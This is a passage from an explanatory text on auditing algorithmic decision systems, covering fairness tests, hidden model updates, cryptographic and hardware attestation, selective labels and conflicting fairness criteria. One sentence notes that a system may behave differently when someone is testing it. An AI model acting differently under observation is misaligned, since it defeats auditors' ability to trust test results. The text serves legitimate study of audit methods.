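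Huang and Hooker applied the test to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for one standard driver in 923 zip codes. To pass, an insurer had to keep the risk-adjusted gap between mostly minority and mostly white zip codes below $18.51 a year and within the equivalent of a four-fifths ratio. All 34 failed, with gaps of $34 to $158. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in minority zip codes, so it easily met the ratio limit and failed only the dollar limit. A regulator that reverses the burden of proof therefore still has to choose the tolerance. They present the results as an illustration, since the data describe neighbourhoods and not individual customers, and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

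An auditor's purpose also affects which mistake matters more. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers a test for screening, which limits missed violations, and a test for formally declaring a violation, which limits false accusations. A regulator might use the first to decide whom to investigate and the second to decide whom to fine.

### What explanation tools can hide

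A test of selection rates doesn't explain them, so auditors without white-box access often turn to "model-agnostic" explanation methods, which need only inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) examines a popular one, the partial dependence plot. To draw one for age, the auditor takes a set of applicants, sets everyone's age to 25, runs the audited tool and averages the scores. Repeating this for every other age gives a curve of average score against age.

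A curve of average scores can be flat even when age has a large effect on individual scores. Suppose that between the ages of 30 and 50 the tool adds ten points to a man's score and subtracts ten from a woman's. With equal numbers of men and women, the average doesn't change, so age appears not to matter. Separate plots for men and women would show the pattern, but the auditor would have to think of making them and know each applicant's sex.

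The plot is also limited to variables the tool takes as inputs. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers in two gender groups. Experience grew with age at a different rate in each group, and the simulated interview decisions favoured older people in one group and younger people in the other. A model that used only experience gave a single curve relating experience to the chance of an interview. The curve did not show gender, although gender had shaped both the applicants' experience and the decisions the model learned from. When Hansen and Loftus gave a second model age and gender as well, they could draw a separate curve for each group.

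The plot also depends on whose data it uses. In the simulation, 63% of one gender group applied for jobs but only 23% of the other did, so a plot drawn from applicants does not represent all job seekers well.

The simulation shows that these plots can mislead, but not how often they do. Hansen and Loftus question the use of any model-agnostic explanation in a black-box audit, but their examples cover only some of the popular tools, and they leave others to future work. Explanations from the provider also need checking. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a check in which an auditor or a group of users pools many decisions and their explanations and looks for inconsistencies, and it proves bounds on how many queries this requires.

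### Whether the audited system is the one in use

Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor tested the system the employer uses, on the kind of applicants the employer receives, and nobody has changed the system since. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

A vendor that chooses the test data can get a good result without misreporting anything. The tool in the earlier example favours applicants with warehouse experience. If the vendor tests it on men and women who are equally likely to have that experience, the ratio is 1.00, compared with 0.84 for the employer's own applicants.

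Updates are harder to track when a product relies on another company's model. A hiring tool, for example, might send applications to a large language model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered version identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while switching it to newer models. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the company's safety documents. The study relies on public information, so it does not show that any company has substituted a different model.

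Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall's examples include changes to filters, standing instructions and the rules that route requests between models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions three 2025 incidents in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with modified standing instructions. For the hiring tool, one added instruction to prefer candidates without career breaks could change the impact ratio without a new version of the model.

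The people who use the tool are part of the system too. In one version of the earlier override example, the tool's own recommendations had a ratio of 0.92, and recruiters' overrides lowered it to 0.84. An employer also can't assume that recruiters will correct a biased tool. Huang and Hooker cite research by Rhue in which people rating emotions anchored on biased software scores even after being told about the software's fairness problems. An auditor can study the tool and its users together in what is called a sociotechnical audit. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* describes one design, in which a browser extension alters what an algorithm shows its users and the researchers observe how they respond.

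### Checking the live system

An auditor can avoid vendor-chosen data by testing the live system unannounced with invented applications, as in a field test. But an auditor who has not notified the company gets only minimal access. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that might discourage outside testing. Invented users cover only some of the inputs a complex system uses. YouTube's recommender, for example, uses thousands of input features, and audits with simulated users exploit only a fraction of them (Le Merrer, 2026).

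Continuous testing can catch later changes, but each test adds another chance of error. If each monthly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tool exactly at the threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a method that lets the auditor assess evidence as it arrives and stop early while still controlling the error rates.

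An auditor can also monitor a language model for changes. *Log Probability Tracking* describes a cheap method that follows the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words and can detect a single step of further training. An alarm is a reason to test again, but it doesn't show whether the change did any harm. Some alarms will come from legitimate changes to how the provider runs the model. *CertClaim* (2026) and *API-TAIL* (2026) criticise checks that compare a service with one fixed reference copy, because these can flag an authorised change as a different model.

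Data donated by users show what happened to real people. Diakopoulos considers donated data from an online feed more realistic than data from simulated users. Rejected applicants could donate their applications and rejection letters. But people with a grievance may be more likely to volunteer, so the share of apparent errors among donors would be a poor estimate of the share among all applicants. The letters would also rarely include a score.

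Cryptography can tie an audit to the deployed model without revealing the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses such proofs in three stages. The provider first commits to a model, which fixes the model without disclosing it, and proves that the gap between groups is within a set limit on a test dataset. The provider then answers customers' queries, and each query gets a code that would expose later tampering. Finally, the auditor checks a sample of the answers, and the provider proves that the committed model produced them and that the gap stayed within the limit for real customers.

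The time needed to answer a query has fallen sharply. An earlier system took almost four minutes per query with a tiny network of 130 parameters. OATH takes about a quarter of a second, and the later audit takes under ten seconds for a network of 42.5 million parameters, though large language models can have thousands of times as many.

These proofs establish less than the word "proof" may suggest. OATH covers differences between groups, not the treatment of individuals, and each query must include the protected trait, which some job applicants will not want to give. It certifies the model's answers, not what recruiters do with them. Proofs that a developer trained a model correctly on a given dataset assume that the dataset is authentic, as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states, so somebody still has to vouch for it.

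Secure hardware can also link an audit to the deployed system. Some processors can run software in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system cannot read, and issue a signed report containing a code calculated from that software. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor's tests run inside such an area and the results go to a public registry, where users can check that they are dealing with the audited model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same technology to software that helps assess grant applications. Users have to trust the processor's manufacturer, whose key underlies the signature. Even a harmless update to the software produces a new code, so the old audit no longer covers the system and someone has to run the tests again.

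## Accuracy: what a test result says about performance in use

An accuracy figure describes only how a system performed on the cases tested, even when the auditor has confirmed that the tested system is the live one. The auditor calculates the figure by comparing the system's outputs with ground truth, the outcomes the auditor treats as correct.

### Error rates

Suppose a city uses a score to decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. To test the score, it investigates all 10,000 claims from one year and finds that 100 are fraudulent. A confusion table sorts the claims by whether the score flagged them and whether they were fraudulent.

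| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 honest claims that the score flagged are false positives, and the 20 fraudulent claims that it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the score flagged, 495 / 9,900 = 5%. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it missed, 20 / 100 = 20%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, 80 / 575 = 14%. The other 86% were honest, so a false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of flagged claims are fraudulent.

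The score classified 94.9% of all claims correctly, which is its overall accuracy. A score that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the claims are honest. When an outcome is rare, a system that never detects it can have higher overall accuracy than a useful one.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate p, the share of cases that have the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on an identity that Chouldechova showed in 2017 to hold for any classifier:

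false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If 10% of claims were fraudulent instead of 1%, and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 14% to 64%. The identity also limits how closely error rates can match between groups with different base rates.

Hospitals face the same problem with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of a model sold by Epic, a US supplier of patient-record software. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 227,091 hospital encounters, so a program that never predicted it would have been 96.7% accurate. They instead reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without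 it. Random scores would produce an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC of Epic's model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems in the study.

At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, however, precision was only 13% to 26%. The health system with the highest AUROC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

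A score is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of the claims given a 30% chance of fraud, for example, about 30% should turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 1% of the city's claims were fraudulent, a score that gave every claim a 1% chance of fraud would be calibrated but wouldn't help the city choose which claims to investigate.

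A score can also rank people well without giving probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated the same Epic model in another hospital group and noted that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Likewise, the hiring tool's cut-off of 60 does not mean that an applicant who scores 60 has a 60% chance of doing well.

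### Sampling error

As with the 40 reconstructed rejections, finding no errors in a test doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors in 300 random tests is (1 − e)^300. This is 5% when e is about 1%, so the auditor can rule out error rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the upper bound on the error rate after n tests without an error is about 3 / n. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) reports a model that wrongly rejected none of 109 valid requests and, using a slightly more cautious formula, puts the upper bound on its wrongful rejection rate at about 3.4%.

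The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the auditor drew all 300 applications from the careers website, the bound would not cover paper applications, which the form-reading software might misread more often.

A sample can also be large enough for one measure and too small for another. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten fraudulent ones. If the score missed two of those ten, the estimated false negative rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%.

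### Outcomes that nobody observes

The city could investigate every claim, but an employer can't observe how the people it rejected would have done the job. Suppose the employer hires all 920 applicants whom the tool advanced, and 736 of them do well. If all 1,080 rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool was right about 736 of 2,000 people, or 36.8%. If none would have done well, it was right about 736 + 1,080 = 1,816 people, or 90.8%.

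Outcomes are known only for people the system accepted, so its errors among those it rejected remain unknown. This is called the selective labels problem. The following figures can be calculated from the employer's records.

| Measure | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 36.8% | 90.8% |
| False positive rate | 14.6% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 59.5% |

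Precision is the only measure the employer knows exactly, because it depends only on the people who were hired. But a precision of 80% doesn't show that the tool is better than picking at random, because 80% of the rejected applicants might also have done well.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it "naive" to measure disparities using only the outcomes of accepted people. It also notes that selection rates don't have this problem, since they don't depend on outcomes. The impact ratio of 0.84 is therefore unaffected. In fraud detection, outcomes are usually missing for the claims that weren't flagged, because investigators mostly check flagged claims and so rarely discover the fraud that a score missed.

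The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. Suppose the employer hires 100 of the 1,080 this way and 50 do well. The 95% interval for the share of the whole rejected group who would do well is then about 40% to 60%, which narrows the estimate of the tool's overall accuracy to between 59% and 69%. This assumes that the people chosen accept the job and managers judge them by the same standard as everyone else. The employer also has to take on about 50 people who do badly, and in bail or medical decisions such an experiment could harm people other than the decision-maker.

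A fraud team can do the same by investigating some unflagged claims at random. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of refereeing in the National Basketball Association, points out that adding a random set of reviews to a targeted set gives unbiased estimates if each case's chance of inclusion is known. The league's published reviews lack this information, so the study reports bounds instead.

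Auditors can also use differences in strictness between human decision-makers, as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) does in a method called contraction. Suppose that, before buying the tool, the employer gave two recruiters 1,000 applications each, allocated at random. The lenient recruiter hired 700 people. The strict recruiter hired 460, of whom 322 (70%) did well. The auditor runs the tool on the lenient recruiter's 700 hires, whose outcomes the employer knows, and keeps the 460 with the highest scores. If 368 of them (80%) did well, the tool has improved on the strict recruiter's choices at the same hiring rate.

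This comparison depends on the random allocation, because without it the lenient recruiter might have had better applicants. It also leaves out the 300 people the lenient recruiter rejected, some of whom the tool might have advanced.

An auditor can instead fill in the missing outcomes with a second model. In reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes, the second model learns from accepted applicants and predicts how rejected ones would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which an auditor can get a single estimate instead of a range. One is that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded details would have had the same outcomes on average. This assumption fails if a recruiter rejected people because of something in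 the interview that nobody wrote down. The other, called overlap, is that every type of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

A tool with a strict cut-off satisfies the first assumption if it decides only on recorded details, but it violates overlap, because nobody who scores below 60 is hired. The second model then has to extrapolate to a kind of applicant absent from its training data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They propose learning from cases on which experts consistently agree, which helps only if the experts are right.

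An auditor who can't defend such assumptions can report bounds on accuracy and show how much each added assumption narrows them. For example, assuming that the rejected applicants would have done no better as a group than those hired raises the lower bound from 36.8% to 47.6%. But this presupposes that the tool is no worse than a lottery, which the audit should test.

### The choice of target

All these figures depend on how the employer defines doing well. It might use a manager's rating, the number of boxes packed or whether the person stayed for a year, and the figure of 736 would probably be different for each measure.

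Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of an outcome can change a model's test result. They ran Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored it against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition that yielded 5,832 cases, 0.85 under the one that yielded 3,881 and 0.94 under the one that yielded 2,366.

A target can also be wrong for the system's purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and the hospital automatically identified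 anyone above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But it predicted the need for care badly. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and unequal treatment. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

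To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This simulated swap raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Changing the target had a smaller effect. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the Black share of the highest-scoring 3% was 14.1% for the model that predicted costs and 26.7% for the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

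An accuracy test could not have shown which target was right, because each model did better than the other on the target it was trained to predict. The 3% of patients scored highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of active chronic conditions. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since reducing them was one of the programme's aims. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit that takes the objective as given may certify an unequal policy. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In a first experiment with Obermeyer and colleagues, switching to a target that combined health with cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

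A system can also influence the outcomes used to test it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would help the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that this effect was small. In the hiring example, managers who know employees' scores might give high scorers better ratings.

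### From validation to use

Developers often test a model on a random part of the data they collected to build it, so the test cases come from the same places and period as the training cases. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) found that models predicted hundreds of life outcomes poorly even under these favourable conditions. It warns that the models could perform even worse in deployment, because all its data came from one cohort with outcomes measured at the same time.

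*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures with independent tests. It covered 22 studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, with more than 2.3 million patients in total, and pooled the results where at least two studies had tested the same model.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent studies |
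|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across the sites that tested it. A hospital could therefore no more rely on the pooled average than on Epic's figure.

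Patel and colleagues list several possible causes, including models that fitted quirks of their training data, differences between patients, and changes over time, but the review can't separate their effects. Part of the gap for the end-of-life model probably reflects which patients the studies included. Its AUROC was 0.82 among adults aged 65 or older, but 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer, who are harder to rank because all are seriously ill. Even 0.82 is below Epic's 0.89. Patel and colleagues also note that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, in which case the true gaps would be larger.

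Performance doesn't always fall in use. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version of the sepsis model roughly matched Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86 after each site tuned it on its own past patients. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a field trial of a model that predicted who would return to jail. More than half of the highest-risk people in the control group returned, similar to the model's result in validation.

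Some changes in a population are easier to correct for than others. If fraud becomes rarer but the score's error rates stay the same, the auditor can calculate the new precision from the identity above. But if the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, old data can't show how well the system works now. For example, after an employer automates its warehouse, years of manual packing experience might no longer predict who does well.

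Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, aiming for fewer investigations with a larger share of them justified. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. In a live pilot in 2023, the number of investigations mostly rose and the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's threshold was probably too low, which the city could have fixed, but finds it harder to explain why the model now wrongly flagged different groups. The city shelved the project that November.

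An organisation can discover such problems without affecting anyone by running a system in shadow mode, where it makes predictions on live cases but nobody acts on them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, close to the precision of about 20% that the developers expected. With only 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 31%. Twelve of the 100 received rental assistance through the existing process, which may have kept some from becoming homeless and so made the model look slightly less precise.

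### The claim an accuracy audit can support

Like any other audit claim, an accuracy claim must state limits such as the version, population and period it covers. It must also name the target. For the hiring tool, the auditor could state that 80% of the 920 people hired through version 4 that year were rated satisfactory by their manager six months later. For future hires from similar applicants, the 95% interval for that share is about 77% to 82%. If the employer also hired 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants, with the results given earlier, the auditor could add that the tool classified 59% to 69% of all applicants correctly.

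Shortening this to "the tool is 80% accurate" would confuse precision with accuracy and give a figure well above the audit's range. To apply the findings to next year's applicants, the employer would need either a new test or evidence that the applicants, the job and the way managers rate people have stayed much the same.

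## Fairness: what group comparisons can and cannot show

Managers rated 80% of the tool's hires satisfactory, counting men and women together. Suppose they rated 400 of the 500 men and 336 of the 420 women satisfactory. Both shares are 80%, so the tool's recommendations are equally reliable for men and women. But the tool advances 50% of the men who apply and only 42% of the women. Whether that is fair depends on which quantities ought to be equal.

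### Four criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Most of the common ones compare groups, like the first three in this table.

| Criterion | Other names | What it requires | What the auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Statistical or demographic parity | The tool advances the same share of each group | Each applicant's group and result |
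| Equal error rates | Error rate balance, equalised odds | False positive and false negative rates are the same in each group | Also how every applicant would have done, including those rejected |
| Equal precision | Predictive parity | The same share of each group's selected applicants do well | Also how the selected applicants did |
| Individual fairness | | The tool treats similar people similarly | How similar any two applicants are |

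The employer can check the first and third criteria from its records, but it cannot check error rates because of the selective labels problem. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100% for men and from 13% to 100% for women.

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, give the usual formal statement of individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

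Here d measures how different applicants x and y are, D measures how differently the tool M treats them, and L is a constant. If L is half a point per month of experience, the scores of two otherwise identical applicants whose experience differs by two months can differ by at most one point. The hard part is choosing d. Somebody has to decide whether a year in a supermarket stockroom counts the same as a year in a warehouse, and the auditor can't determine that from the data.

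Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of their scores. If its predictions are better than chance, how the audited model reaches its scores depends on group membership, either directly or through a proxy.

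### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

The women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. If the selection rates are a and b in groups of n and m people, the limits of an approximate 95% interval are

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − a)/(n × a) + (1 − b)/(m × b)])

The interval depends heavily on the number of applicants, even when the rates stay at 42% and 50%.

| Applicants in each group | Ratio | 95% interval |
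|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

With 200 people in each group, the data fit both a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths criterion and one that slightly favours women. With 10,000 in each group, the tool passes, but chance no longer plausibly explains the gap between men and women. Ferrara criticises comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold because it produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

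The formula accounts only for chance. Missing data can add much more uncertainty, and collecting more records of the same quality doesn't reduce it. Suppose another 500 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 200 of them. If those 200 were all men and the other 300 were all women, the selection rates would be 700/1,200 for men and 420/1,300 for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.55. If instead the 200 were all women and the 300 all men, the ratio would be 1.34.

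An auditor who drops these 500 people and reports 0.84 is assuming that the ratio would stay at about 0.84 if they were included. That would hold if men and women were equally likely to leave the question blank, both among those advanced and among those rejected. But women who expect discrimination might be more likely to leave it blank. The auditor could contact a random sample of the 500 and ask them, or report the bounds.

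### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The qualified share is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups the tool advances 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it advances are qualified.

In group A, the tool advances 400 of the 500 qualified people. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it advances, so it must also advance 100 of the 500 unqualified people, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it advances 240 of the 300 qualified people and 60 of the 700 unqualified people, a false positive rate of 8.6%. The selection rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.6.

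The same steps work for any numbers. If p is the share of a group that is qualified and TPR is the share of qualified people the tool advances, it correctly advances p × TPR of the group. If PPV is its precision, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for every correct one. Dividing the wrong selections by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − p, gives the identity used earlier for the fraud score, with TPR in place of 1 minus the false negative rate:

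FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no wrong selections. The employer could change how the tool treats group B, but that would only replace one disparity with another. In the next table, the tool still advances 80% of the qualified people in both groups, and group A's figures stay the same.

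| What the employer equalises | Group B's selection rate | Group B's precision | Group B's false positive rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (20%) | 38% | 63% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Selection rate (50%) | 50% | 48% | 37% | 1.00 |

Even a perfect tool, which advanced every qualified person and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.6.

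This arithmetic was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score. ProPublica objected that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both statements. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect score that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal error rates.

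Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that give probabilities. They ask for a score that is calibrated within each group. They also ask that people who go on to have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

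p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p satisfies this equation for a given x and y, so two groups can have the same x and y only if their base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as software.

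### Choosing a criterion

Base rates usually differ at least a little between groups, and prediction is rarely perfect. If someone calls a system "fair" without naming a criterion, critics can therefore object that it violates some reasonable criterion. An auditor can avoid this objection by claiming only that the system met a specific criterion, such as selection-rate parity, within a stated tolerance.

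Law or policy can set the criterion, and a regulator that names one gives the auditor a question with a definite answer. Kleinberg and colleagues note that selection-rate parity is sometimes a legal requirement. Chouldechova, who describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", considers selection-rate parity well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. However, the disparities under the other criteria remain, and somebody has to justify them to the people affected.

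*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to its welfare, because the rate depends on how risk is distributed across the group. In the earlier fraud example, the score flagged 495 of 9,900 honest claims, or 5%. If another 9,900 people made obviously honest claims and the score flagged none of them, the rate would halve, but 495 honest people would still face an investigation. Making the predictions for a group less accurate can also lower its false positive rate.

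Auditors must also choose whom to compare. In the earlier example of a tool that favours warehouse experience, the women's ratio was 0.84 overall but 1.00 at each level of experience, because the tool ignored sex. The comparison within levels is more informative if the job requires experience. But if new staff can learn the work in a week, the preference for experience may itself be the problem, and comparing within levels would hide it.

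### Subgroups

A tool can treat men and women equally overall and still treat some women very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects only Black men and white women from a population in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equally common. The classifier selects half of each sex and half of each race, so comparing selection rates by race or sex alone gives a ratio of 1.00, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

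The obvious remedy is to check combinations of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so the employer's 2,000 applicants would average about two per combination. Even if the auditor had 100 subgroups that were large enough to test, about five would look unfairly treated by chance alone at the 5% level.

Kearns and colleagues handle small subgroups by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so that tiny groups have little effect on the result. This makes the estimates more stable, but a tool can then pass the audit even if it treats a small group severely. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, and the tool rejects all of them while advancing 46% of applicants overall. The weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.46 = 0.0046, which is below a limit of 0.01.

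Checking combinations of protected characteristics one by one also soon takes too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as finding a rule of a given form that uses applicants' protected characteristics to predict the tool's decisions better than chance. This is a version of a known problem in machine learning, which no efficient method is likely to solve in every case, even for simple rules.

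Standard learning methods often work well in practice for finding badly treated subgroups. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. Anyone can confirm a badly treated subgroup by counting once a search has found it, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

An auditor also cannot demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because "qualified people whom the tool rejected" is a subgroup, and every imperfect tool fails it. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics matter. Subgroup gaps also occur outside invented examples. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods for correcting bias often achieved parity on single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations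 of them.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates who fit an employer's vacancy, and send the employer a shortlist. The audit followed seven stages of this process, from receiving a vacancy to sending the shortlist. It used data on about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

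Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that Galdón-Clavell reports as not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. At the shortlisting stage, the results for some groups of vacancies and candidates were very different.

| Vacancies or candidates | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
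| Salary under €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 0.78 |

Three of the six ratios are below 0.8, which Galdón-Clavell treats as a benchmark rather than a legal test. Analysts, not candidates, chose which vacancies to match people to, so the gap in full-time work doesn't simply reflect women applying for different jobs. But the data don't include qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. It also could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform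 matched and ranked people.

The overall parity should also be interpreted cautiously. The agency doesn't systematically collect information on what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the parity figure comes from the weakest part of the data. One person can also appear in many pairings, but standard significance tests treat each pairing as independent evidence, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

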